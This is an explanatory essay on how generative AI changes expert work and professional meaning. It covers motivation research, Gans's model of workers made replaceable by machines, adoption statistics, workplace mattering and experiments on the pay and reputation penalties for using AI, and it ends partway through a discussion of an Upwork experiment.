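# How automating expert work affects professional motivation and meaning, and how managers can keep skilled staff engaged

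## Why skilled people put effort into their work, and what AI changes in it

Expert knowledge work, such as engineering, medicine, research, law or professional writing, depends on long training and judgement. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, now does part of it. This can change the work so that experts care about it less, even if they keep their jobs and pay. Public debate is mostly about who will lose a job or earn less. The loss of motivation also matters to employers, because experts do a good deal that managers can't easily order or check.

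A policy analyst, for example, might once have spent three weeks on a report about hospital waiting times. She chose the angle, found the data, got stuck, worked out that most of the delay came from one badly run booking system, and wrote it up. Now an AI model drafts the report in an hour, and she spends two days checking the figures, fixing the argument and signing it off. Her salary and title are the same, and the report may well be better, but she does much less of the investigation herself.

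Few economists seem to believe that people work only for pay, although the textbook model of labour supply assumes it. In that model, as Susskind (2023) describes it in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, effort is purely a burden, which people bear only because someone pays them. The analyst would then have lost nothing and would be better off, since she earns the same wage for less effort. Stevenson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, writes that economists' worry about jobs reflects a belief that work matters apart from the income it provides, and that lost income should be easier to replace than lost status. Stevenson was thinking of people whose skills are no longer in demand. The analyst's case separates the two losses more clearly, because she keeps her income.

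### Motives and needs

Psychologists distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation is willingness to do a task because the task itself is satisfying. An analyst, for example, may enjoy finding the cause of a delay enough to do some of that work in her free time. Extrinsic motivation is willingness to do a task for something that follows from it, such as a salary, a promotion, praise or avoiding conflict with the boss. Most jobs involve both, but only the person who does the task gets the intrinsic reward. If an AI model finds the cause of the delay, the analyst still gets her salary but loses the satisfaction of finding it herself.

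Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, distinguishes extrinsic motives by how far people have made them their own. The analyst might work hard because a manager is watching, because she would feel guilty otherwise, or because she thinks sick people should not wait eight months for an operation. All three motives are extrinsic, since none of the satisfaction comes from the task. But the concern for patients is her own reason, and the theory predicts that such a reason will keep her going far longer than surveillance will.

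According to the theory, people find intrinsic motivation, and take on outside goals as their own, where their surroundings meet three psychological needs:

- Autonomy is the sense of acting by one's own choice. It doesn't require working alone, and someone can follow an instruction autonomously if she agrees with it.
- Competence is the sense of being effective, above all at something difficult.
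- Relatedness is the sense of being connected to other people, of mattering to them and caring about them.

An AI draft could make any of these needs easier or harder to meet. A draft that already has a structure and conclusion leaves the analyst fewer choices, but she may get to choose more of the questions. Checking the draft may feel like less of an achievement than writing it, or more of one if the errors are subtle. Colleagues who used to ask her for help may ask a chatbot instead, or she may have more time for them. Much depends on how her employer arranges the work. Susskind cites a body of research in which people with autonomy, a sense of competence, good relations with colleagues and fair treatment work harder and are more satisfied. But he warns that many formal studies of work and meaning use unrepresentative samples or draw conclusions that simple correlations can't support.

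### Meaning as part of the pay

Economists who take meaning seriously usually treat it as an amenity, a benefit like a short commute that makes people willing to accept lower pay or work harder. In the simplest version, *c* is what the effort costs the worker and *m* is what the meaning is worth to her, both in money, and the lowest wage she will accept (her reservation wage) is *c* − *m*. If a day of the analyst's old work cost her $400 in effort and gave her $150 in meaning, she would have done it for $250. If AI brings the effort down to $350 and the meaning down to $50, she now wants $300, even though the day is easier. If the meaning had fallen only to $120, she would do the day for $230 and be better off than before. Whether AI makes a job better or worse therefore depends on whether effort or meaning falls more, and the textbook model leaves out meaning.

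The trade of pay for meaning is hard to see in ordinary wage data. Researchers have asked whether people accept less pay to work for a non-profit, and whether scientists accept less for the right to publish, but people who choose such jobs may also differ in ability. *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) avoided this problem with an experiment that has become the standard demonstration.

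Researchers recruited 40 male Harvard undergraduates and paid them to build Bionicles, 40-piece Lego figures that took about ten minutes each. The first figure earned $2.00, the second $1.89, and the pay kept falling by 11 cents per figure until it reached two cents for the twentieth and every one after that. The students chose when to stop. For half of them, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed the same pieces back. The researchers called this the Sisyphus condition, after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill forever. Both groups had the same pay, figures and instructions, and could see a running count of what they had built.

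Students whose figures stayed on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those in the Sisyphus group, whose figures were taken apart, built 7.2. The median student stopped when the pay per figure was $1.01 in the first group and $1.40 in the Sisyphus group, so taking the figures apart raised the pay students required by about 40%. When the researchers paid other people to predict the result, most got the direction right, but their average guess was about half the real difference. Managers who rely on intuition may also underestimate the effect.

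A less well-known result is that speed was related to output differently in the two groups. Where the figures stayed on the desk, students who built the first one quickly tended to go on to build more (a correlation of 0.45). In the Sisyphus group the correlation was −0.27, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 20 students. The one-line formula doesn't predict this difference, because it treats meaning as a fixed sum on top of the wage, so speed should affect output in the same way in both groups. Skill apparently no longer led to more output when the work came to nothing. The groups were small and the finding needs more evidence, but it suggests that a loss of meaning could reduce output most among an employer's most skilled people.

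A companion experiment with 104 students at MIT compared having one's work ignored with seeing it destroyed. The students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter s, again for falling pay. One group wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. For the second group he put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, and for the third he shredded them. The students whose work was acknowledged continued, on average, until the pay had fallen to about 15 cents a sheet, and almost half of them carried on until it reached zero. On average, those whose work was ignored stopped at 26 cents and those whose work was shredded stopped at 28. Ariely and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these last two groups.

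These results may not apply fully to the analyst. Nobody takes her report apart in front of her, and unlike a student building with Lego, she has a career and a reputation to think of. The researchers also chose dull tasks to see what happens when almost no meaning is left to remove. Doctors and scientists have far more to lose, but also more to fall back on, so the 40% could be too low or too high for them. The analyst is probably most like the participants whose letter searches were ignored, because her corrections disappear into a document that looks much as it did before, and quite possibly no one notices them. The researchers doubted that splitting work into small components was wise, since people who do one component find it harder to see what the whole is for.

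Later experiments mostly support the basic point. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers told people either that their work would help someone or that it would be thrown away. People who thought a task mattered put in more effort and produced more, and in some studies they accepted lower pay.

These experiments change the meaning of a task, which Nikolova and colleagues distinguish from the meaning of a job. Task meaning is the significance or value a person sees in one particular activity. The meaning of a job is a broader judgement, which on their account reflects how far the work as a whole satisfies the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. A person can find one without the other. The analyst may find checking drafts tedious and still think her job worthwhile, because ministers read the reports and she likes her team.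 Or she may enjoy every puzzle but suspect that the reports change nothing. So an experiment in which AI makes a half-hour task less meaningful doesn't show that it makes a career less meaningful, and job satisfaction can hold steady in a survey even when someone has lost the one task they loved. People also differ in how much meaning they expect from a job. Susskind reports that when adults in 17 advanced economies were asked what gives their life meaning, only a quarter mentioned their occupation. The share is presumably higher among people who trained for ten years.

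### How far AI has entered expert work

Generative AI use is common across the US workforce but takes up little work time. Early in 2026, 43% of workers used it for their jobs, but it accounted for only 5.2% of work hours, according to figures cited by Nikolova and colleagues. Newer figures are somewhat higher. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of workers at 45% in May. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same national survey, puts the share of work hours at 6.3% in the second quarter and reports that workers estimated they saved 2.2% of their hours.

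Polls on AI use at work get different answers depending on how they word the question. The polling company Gallup asks about AI in general, and Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 52% of US workers used it in their role in the second quarter, but only 15% used it daily. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three surveys, of which two show use at work rising towards half of workers and one shows it falling.

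By contrast, generative AI is common among experts who work at a screen. In the data that Bick and colleagues pooled from August 2025 to May 2026, 87% of computer and information research scientists used it at work, as did 79% of software developers and 79% of market research analysts and marketing specialists. Use was much lower in hands-on care, at about 10% of licensed practical nurses. Of the workers who prepare research reports, 61% used AI for that task, one of the highest rates for any task, so the analyst at the start of this section is now fairly ordinary. No task passed 70%, and the researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow", so two analysts with the same job title may work in quite different ways.

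Experts also use generative AI for a larger share of their work hours than other workers do. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that people in computer and mathematical occupations used it during 15.1% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 9.2% at the end of 2024. That is about six hours in a 40-hour week, counting non-users as zero. For life, physical and social scientists, the estimate is 10.1%, up from 3.9% a year earlier. It was 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and it probably fluctuates because a general survey reaches few scientists.

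Surveys of single professions suggest even heavier use, although people who like AI may be more likely to answer them. PolicyViz (2026) summarises a poll of 322 members of an American association for public policy research, a field close to our analyst's. In the past year, 84% had used an AI assistant for research or analysis, and a third used one daily. Many people have also moved from chatbots to agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 37% of its respondents were using agents at work every day in April, up from 14% in its 2025 survey. The figure was 40% among developers and 28% among academic researchers.

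The share of working hours spent using AI probably understates how much the work has changed. The estimates count only the time people spend using the tool, so an agent that works through the night adds almost nothing to them. In the analyst's case, one hour of the model's work replaces most of three weeks. Gallup's latest report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), is consistent with this. Frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. In the view of Nikolova and colleagues, the work has shifted for many of these users from producing first drafts towards judging them.

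### Six things the analyst could lose

When AI can do much of an analyst's work, she could stop being needed, in the sense that the report would turn out about as well without her. Her colleagues could credit the software, and she would then miss out on the praise and promotions that used to follow a good report. Even if everyone else gave her full credit, she might feel no ownership, meaning she wouldn't see the result as her own accomplishment. She could lose the enjoyment of solving hard problems and be left with the proofreading. Her professional identity could suffer if, for twenty years, being an analyst has meant being able to do what the model now does. And she could lose her sense of purpose if shorter waits for patients no longer seem to depend on people like her.

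## Being needed when a machine could do the job

In the working paper *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that a machine can make a job less meaningful before anyone uses the machine. His mathematical model describes people who keep their jobs after a machine becomes able to do them.

Workers in the model get meaning from producing something useful and from knowing that it depended on them. The analyst may be glad that her department has a good report on hospital waiting times, and also glad that the report is good because of her. She can credit herself with her own difference, the part of the report's value that would not exist without her. This is the report's value minus the fallback, which is the value her department would get if she didn't do the task. If her report is worth 100 and the fallback is worth 20, her own difference is 80.

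A capable machine raises the fallback. The analyst's report is as useful to patients as before, so the first source of meaning remains. But if her report is worth 100 and an AI model could have produced one worth 90, the difference she makes falls to 10. This holds even if her department has never used the model, because the fallback is what would happen in her absence.

The Lego experiment is weak evidence about Gans's case because the finished work in the experiment disappeared. In Gans's case, people go on using the product, and the only change is whether making it required this particular worker.

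### An illustration with numbers

In this made-up example, the analyst's report is worth 100 and the fallback is worth 20, as above. She therefore makes a difference of 80, which she values at a quarter of its size (a weight of 0.25), so it gives her meaning worth 20. She could get a reward of 60 elsewhere, so her wage and the meaning together must come to at least 60. Her department therefore pays her 40 and keeps the remaining 60. The example leaves out her pleasure in producing something useful, since the machine's existence doesn't affect it.

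Suppose a machine can now produce reports worth 90 at a cost of 40. The department would keep 50 with the machine, less than the 60 it keeps with the analyst, so on the old terms it has no reason to switch. But once the analyst knows about the machine, her fallback is 90, the difference she makes is 10, and the meaning she gets from the work is worth only 2.5. She now wants a wage of 57.5 to stay. That would leave the department with 42.5, less than it would keep with the machine, so it replaces her.

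| | Value of the report | Meaning to the analyst | Wage or machine cost | What the department keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, before the machine | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Analyst, once she knows of the machine | 100 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Machine | 90 | none | 40 | 50 |

The analyst gets 60 in every row because she can find an equally good job elsewhere, so the last column also measures the total value left over, which falls from 60 to 50. The department ends up with a worse report and less money, but it has made the right choice given what the analyst now costs.

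An analyst who found no meaning in the work would have wanted 60 in pay from the start, leaving the department 40, so the department would have chosen the machine. Meaning replaced a third of the pay the analyst would otherwise have needed to stay. The result doesn't depend much on the weight of 0.25. With these numbers, knowledge of the machine leads to the analyst losing her job at any weight between 0.125 and 1. Below that range the department would have bought the machine anyway, and above it she stays.

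Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) had already warned in *Automation and New Tasks* that the technologies that threaten jobs and wages are the "so-so" ones, which replace workers but raise productivity too little to create much demand for labour elsewhere. Gans adds that firms might adopt such machines because employing people has become more expensive.

The example assumes that the analyst competes with the machine and never uses it. If she works with it and her reports are then worth 130, while the machine's reports alone would still be worth 90, the difference she makes is 40 and her meaning is 10, so she has lost half of her meaning instead of nearly all of it. To lose none, she would have to produce reports worth 170.

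### Who pays for the lost meaning

In the table, the analyst's wage rises by exactly as much as her meaning falls, so the employer pays for the loss. Few experts can renegotiate their salary whenever a better model comes out, so Gans also looks at wage contracts signed before the machine arrived. A person on such a contract may earn more than the minimum needed to keep her in the job, and economists call the excess a rent.

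Suppose the law requires a human analyst, so the department can't use the machine, and her existing contract pays her 50 instead of 40. Her total reward was 70, of which 10 was rent, so she can lose 10 before she is ready to leave. The machine then reduces the meaning she gets from her work by 17.5, and the department has to give her a raise of 7.5 to keep her. If her contract had paid 60, she would have stayed without a raise. An employer's best-paid experts could therefore lose a great deal of meaning without any of them resigning, and a manager who looked only at staff turnover would miss it.

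Gans shows that a developer can profit from selling a machine that leaves the developer and its customer worse off in total. Suppose the 40 covers only the cost of running the machine, and an outside developer charges a licence fee on top. The department will pay no more than the gap between what it keeps with the machine and what it keeps with the analyst. Before the invention, it kept more with the analyst than it would have with the machine, so it would have paid no fee. Now it keeps 42.5 with her and would keep 50 with the machine, so the developer can charge 7.5. The whole fee comes from the meaning that the invention removed from her work. The department is 17.5 worse off than before the invention and the developer is 7.5 better off, a net loss of 10 before development costs. The developer still makes a profit if the machine cost less than 7.5 to develop.

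In the first version of the paper, Gans called this a "meaning externality". An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who decided to cause it. A department that invented the machine for its own use would see its own wage bill rise, and might decide against inventing it. But analysts in other departments, even those that never buy the machine, also find their work less meaningful once they hear about it, and no inventor bears that loss.

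The developer can profit from the work's lost meaning only if wages rise to compensate for it. If the analyst is on a generous old contract and puts up with the loss, her department pays her no more than before, and the developer has no grounds for a higher fee.

Gans also finds that developers may prefer to automate the more meaningful of two jobs. Suppose the machine's reports are worth 110. The analyst's own difference is then −10, because the department would get a better report without her. Her meaning is −2.5, so she wants to be paid 62.5 to stay. The department would keep 37.5 with her and 70 with the machine before paying the developer, so the developer can charge up to 32.5. A colleague also produces work worth 100, but he finds no meaning in it and has always earned 60. The department keeps 40 with him, so it would pay up to 30 to replace him. The machine would add 30 to total value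 in his job and only 10 in hers, yet the developer earns more by automating hers.

Publicity can do damage even without a machine. In the first version of the paper, Gans separated a machine's technical quality from its salience, or how prominent it is in people's minds. Better quality improves output, whereas salience only weakens the human alternative. If a misleading demonstration convinces the analyst that software could replace her when it can't, the department still has to pay her 57.5 and gets nothing in return.

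### Machines and colleagues as replacements

The model's results depend on how much people care about the difference they personally make, and it isn't obvious that most people do. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, found that a third of workers were "intrinsically" motivated, which covers a sense of purpose, learning and a feeling of contributing to society. Another 17% valued their job for recognition and prestige. But someone who works to learn has no reason to care about the fallback, and someone who wants to contribute to society might be content to produce something useful even if another person or a machine could have made it. Experts don't necessarily care more than others, since in Jacobs's data neither income nor occupation clearly predicted whether people valued their work for reasons other than money.

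Survey questions seldom distinguish whether a worker is needed from whether the task matters. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) comes close with the statement "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change." But a worker might agree because the task is pointless, or because it is vital and someone else would do it just as well. Gans's argument is about the second case, where someone or something else could do a vital task.

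A bigger problem is that most employees were always replaceable by another person. If the analyst resigned, her department would hire someone else, and after a few months it might have reports worth 95 again. By the arithmetic above, the difference she made was then only ever 5 and her meaning 1.25, so she had almost no meaning to lose to a machine. The model can explain a large loss only if people think about human replacements differently from machines.

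They may have good reason to. Hiring takes time, and the work doesn't get done in the meantime. A human replacement also has to leave some other job, so if the analyst stays, that person can keep doing useful work there. Another copy of the software takes nobody away from other work. People may also not think about the stranger who would get their job, whereas they see what the AI model can do every day.

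Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* summarises an experiment in which researchers showed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands the same slogans for public health campaigns. They told some participants that an AI system had written the slogans and others that a human professional had. The job was already done in both cases, but the participants who thought AI had done it found the task somewhat less meaningful and were 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own.

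That supports the idea that a machine puts people off more than a human rival does. But the participants were members of the public with no career in slogans at stake, so their situation differs from the analyst's. They may also have concluded that writing slogans must be trivial if software can do it, which is different from thinking that nobody needs their slogans.

There is also some workplace evidence, although it concerns industrial robots. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a study by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev that combined worker surveys with data on robots in 20 European countries. Robot use rose by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020, and the researchers linked this to a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. That is a small effect for such a large increase. It also can't be attributed to Gans's mechanism alone, because the robots were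 in use and had presumably changed people's daily work.

Finally, a department may not use a machine even if it could do the analyst's job. Suppose the machine's reports are worth 90 but cost 80 to produce. Using it would leave the department with 10, less than the 20 it gets by making do, so it wouldn't use the machine even if the analyst left. The difference she makes is still 80. If an impressive demonstration has convinced her that she makes less difference, her manager could correct the mistake by explaining what the department would do without her. When the machine costs 40, as in the main example, the department would use it, and the same explanation would confirm her fears.

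### When the belief was false

Perhaps it shouldn't count as a loss when someone merely learns the truth. SmarterArticles reports that Gans partly concedes this, acknowledging that his measure of welfare includes all the meaning people experience, even if it rests on a belief that a truthful demonstration might dispel. A doctor who has prescribed a treatment with pride for years also loses something when a trial shows that it doesn't work, but hardly anyone would count that loss against the trial.

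The objection works better against publicity than against invention. If the machine already exists and the analyst hasn't heard of it, she is wrong to think that her department would be stuck without her, and a demonstration corrects her mistake. But before anyone built the machine, she was right that her department depended on her. The invention ended that dependence, so she lost something real as well as a pleasant belief. Gans strengthens the argument in the revised abstract by attributing the lost meaning to the invention, where the first version stressed the public demonstration.

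Even a real loss wouldn't justify keeping quiet about what machines can do. Young people would go on spending ten years training for work in which they were no longer needed, and they would presumably rather know. Gans shows only that a profitable invention *can* lower welfare. If the machine's reports in the example had been worth 110, total value would have risen despite the analyst's loss.

### Being asked less often

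People are more likely to notice that nobody has asked them a question all week than to calculate a fallback. Zach Mercurio, a researcher and adviser on leadership at Colorado State University, wrote about this in *Harvard Business Review* in November 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) recounts his example of a manager at a building materials company, who told him, "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot," referring to Microsoft's AI assistant. The manager said he sometimes wondered what his point was.

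Mercurio writes about mattering, the feeling of being noticed, affirmed and needed by other people. The idea goes back to the sociologist Morris Rosenberg, who studied adolescents and their parents. In 1981 he and Bonnie McCullough divided mattering into three parts: the sense that others depend on us, regard us as important and pay attention to us. Rosenberg thought attention was the most central.

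How much someone matters to her colleagues can differ from how much difference her work makes. An engineer who keeps a payment system running may make an enormous difference, even though nobody thinks of her until it fails. An analyst's colleagues, meanwhile, might keep bringing her questions that a chatbot could answer, because they trust her or like talking to her. She would then matter to them even if her work made almost no difference. That should be some comfort to managers, who can do little about how good the next AI model is but have some influence over whether people consult one another.

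BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States. SmarterArticles reports that 83% used AI in place of a colleague to find something out quickly, and 37% used it in place of a routine chat or check-in. Only 20% said they habitually go to AI instead of their colleagues, but 49% said teammates come to them less often because those teammates ask AI first.

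The 49% fits the manager's complaint, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the drop in questions. People have some idea of how many questions they get, but they can't see what their colleagues type into a chatbot, so the reason they give is partly a guess. The survey also has no comparison group of similar workers whose teams don't use AI. Some respondents might have had fewer questions anyway, perhaps because their colleagues work from home more or have learned the job.

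BetterUp also has something to sell. Its chief executive described it as a pioneer of virtual coaching in an interview with the World Economic Forum. BetterUp's *The fastest-declining metric in your workforce* reports that, across more than 92,000 workers, the sense of mattering was falling faster than engagement, well-being or productivity. The article doesn't give the size of the fall or explain how BetterUp measured it, and it ends by inviting the reader to request a demo. This doesn't make the survey wrong, but BetterUp has an obvious interest in finding that workers have lost their sense of mattering, because it offers to restore it.

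A randomised experiment provides better evidence that AI replaces requests for help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, a single day. Most of them (84%) said they used AI mainly for productivity rather than for company. The two-week group became less lonely than the control group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they had resumed using AI. They also saw more people in person. In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

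The experiment covered everyday life, not specifically offices, and its loneliness results are for the people who did the asking. We can only infer, though reasonably, that the people they asked felt more needed. At work, the change may also be too small for most people to notice. In Gallup's November report, Kemp found that most people who use AI frequently saw no change in how much they collaborate. This needn't contradict the BetterUp figures, because few people would count a two-minute question about a spreadsheet as collaboration.

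Colleagues who ask an expert fewer questions don't necessarily value her less. Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 2025 about why they turn to AI instead of a colleague. According to SmarterArticles, the most common reason was that AI is available around the clock (42%), followed by its speed and quality (30%). The expert may even be relieved to lose the easy questions if people still bring her the hard ones.

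But colleagues learn what she knows partly by asking her easy questions. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, which people keep up to date by asking each other questions. A new colleague who has only asked a chatbot about waiting times may not think of the analyst when a difficult problem comes up.

An AI teammate can also weaken people's sense of status even when it contributes little. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nixon, Choi and colleagues in which 33 small groups of students at the University of California, Irvine, discussed in a chat window whether to rescue a stranded climber. In 16 of the groups, one of the three members was an AI system with the persona of a fellow student. It talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information. The two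 humans became less responsive to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status.

Gans's model doesn't predict this, since a teammate that adds so little hardly raises the fallback. The students apparently felt less important because they got less attention from each other. They had known the task for about eighteen minutes, and colleagues who have worked together for ten years might be harder to distract. But if the same thing happens in offices, an expert could feel unneeded beside an AI system that is far from able to replace her.

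## How managers and colleagues credit work done with AI

The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* retells a Business Insider story about an employee named Aubrey, who spent more than a year speeding up an expensive medical manufacturing process. When she finished, her manager asked her to tell senior leaders that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had done the work. She praised Claude but made clear that she had done most of the work herself. Her manager interrupted and told the leaders that she had built the whole thing in a minute with AI. Weeks later she got a lukewarm annual review, and her manager admitted that the presentation had counted against her. The story is one person's account of a dispute with her manager.

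If Aubrey's account is right, the project depended heavily on her, so she had no reason to feel unneeded. But she lost credit in the meeting and recognition in the review. Credit is the share of a result that other people attribute to a worker. Recognition is the thanks, praise, status, pay or promotion that others give for a contribution. It often follows credit, but not always. Everyone may know who wrote a report, but there may be no money for bonuses that year. A manager may also thank a whole team when two of its members did nothing.

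The same article describes Deepak, an IT developer in India who began crediting the coding agents he used. His managers came to assume the agents had done all his good work, and he thinks this stalled a promotion. Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, but researchers have run dozens of experiments on the question.

### Less pay for the same work

The AI penalty is the reduction in pay or esteem that evaluators impose on a worker for using AI. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants. An earlier version, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 of these studies. In both versions, participants consistently set lower pay for workers who had used AI.

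The penalty appeared across different tasks, types of worker and forms of payment. To check that it wasn't limited to hypothetical pay, the researchers also had participants decide what real gig workers would receive. The workers who had used AI again got less.

A customer who pays less for work done with AI may simply think the job took less time. Suppose one designer makes a poster in four hours without AI and gets $50, while another makes a similar one in an hour with AI and gets $35. The first earns $12.50 an hour and the second $35. The AI user is better off despite the lower fee if she can sell the three hours she saves. A salaried designer can't, because her employer gets those hours, so a smaller bonus leaves her worse off.

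Kim and colleagues found that two beliefs explain the lower pay. Participants thought AI users had put in less effort and had less creative agency, meaning they were less the source of the central idea or decision. Doubts about quality can't be the whole explanation, since the penalty held across different perceptions of how good the output was.

A worker can't do much about perceived effort, since saving effort is usually the reason for using AI. But she can keep creative agency, and workers who kept it over the core of a task recovered most of the lost pay. Contracts that rule out pay cuts also reduced the penalty. The policy analyst's credit for the hospital report would then depend less on how many sentences the model wrote than on who worked out that the booking system was causing the delays.

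But her manager has to know that. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told reporters that when someone discloses AI use without details, managers seem to assume it reduced the person's agency. An analyst who writes "prepared with AI assistance" at the top of her report may lose credit for an idea that was entirely hers.

### Lower opinions of people who use AI

Evaluators also think less of AI users as people. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone about the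 tool.

The second experiment showed that they had reason to worry. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference. Since employees helped by a colleague were rated better than AI users, needing help does not fully explain the low ratings.

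Creative work shows a similar pattern. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire found no reliable difference in how people judged work made with AI and work made with another human. But people thought the creators who used AI had put in less effort, and so saw them as less competent and less warm, and trusted them less.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code. Some read that another engineer had written it with AI, and others read that the engineer had written it without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

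The experiment was part of an attempt to explain why so few engineers at a large technology company used its AI coding assistant. The company had installed the tool on every work device and promoted it heavily, yet data on 28,698 engineers showed low and uneven adoption in 2024 (Çıtak, 2025). Fear for their reputations would help explain this, although the engineers may also have found the assistant unhelpful.

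People also trust someone less when that person admits to using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann consistently found this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The effect held even when the person had used AI only for proofreading. Schilke and Reimann report that it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an employer can't remove the penalty just by making everyone disclose. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

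Newer experiments have also found large penalties. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes a study by Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and others in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They had a 68% chance of trusting it if the employee hadn't used AI and a 24% chance if the employee had. The supervisors weren't judging the report's quality, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in an office where they could read it.

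Patients may react the same way bosses do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, researchers showed 1,030 people advertisements for fictional family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The word "never" may have sounded like a selling point, which would exaggerate the penalty. The penalty was larger among younger participants, so it may not fade just because a generation grows up with chatbots.

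### When the penalty shrinks or disappears

Evaluators who use AI themselves are much more lenient. In the code-review experiment, the penalty came entirely from engineers who had not adopted the AI assistant. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a penalty of 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of ratings) among non-adopters and 0.02, practically nothing, among adopters. Only 41% of the company's engineers had adopted the tool, so the harsher group was the majority. According to Tech Monitor, male non-adopters judged women who had used AI 26% more harshly than men who had.

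Reif and colleagues had 1,718 people act as hiring managers and choose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, and paid them according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it frequently tended to choose daily users.

The penalty for using AI also depends on the task. In their last experiment, 1,006 people assessed candidates for either a manual job, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital job, and participants even thought AI users slightly better suited to it. This suggests that people object less to AI where it is obviously the right tool, although writing emails is very different from diagnosing a patient.

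Butler and colleagues then tested whether the penalty persists where almost everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, they had 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code themselves, each review four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether a note said that the author had used AI, and whether the author was a beginner or a senior engineer. The AI note lowered ratings of competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error rules out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found.

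The reviewers did show bias, rating the same code as worse, less readable and less secure if its author had a junior title. But Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had noticed the AI note, which was part of a short message beside the code. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the note and 7 of 236 on code without it, so some clearly saw the note, but others may have missed it. Microsoft's engineers may also be unusually comfortable with AI tools, since the company sells them.

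Familiarity with AI may not be enough to remove the penalty for using it. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Most likely, the penalty has faded in some software teams but remains substantial in medicine and general management, where people disagree more about what AI should do.

AI evaluators may also judge work by how much of it was done with AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers (2026)* reports that AI systems rating otherwise identical research papers did not mark a paper down for disclosing AI assistance, but did when it disclosed that AI agents had carried out more of the research. This resembles the human concern with creative agency, though the systems were supposed to rate the papers and not their authors.

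### Bias or reasonable inference?

Somewhat lower marks for identical work can be reasonable when AI helped produce it, even though they look unfair. If a piece of code is worth 10 and the AI model contributed 2, the engineer contributed 8, and someone who wrote all of it alone has shown more skill. Reif (2024) calls the problem attributional ambiguity. AI reduces the effort and ability that a result requires, so the result is weaker evidence of the person's own. The experiments establish that the AI label caused the lower ratings, but not whether those ratings were wrong.

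To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with how well the people go on to perform. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, came closest to this. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to identify what was in 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. He later rehired some of them to score other returning workers, whose accuracy and reliance on AI they could see. The scorers were each matched with a worker, more likely one they had scored highly, and earned money for each correct answer that worker gave on the same task.

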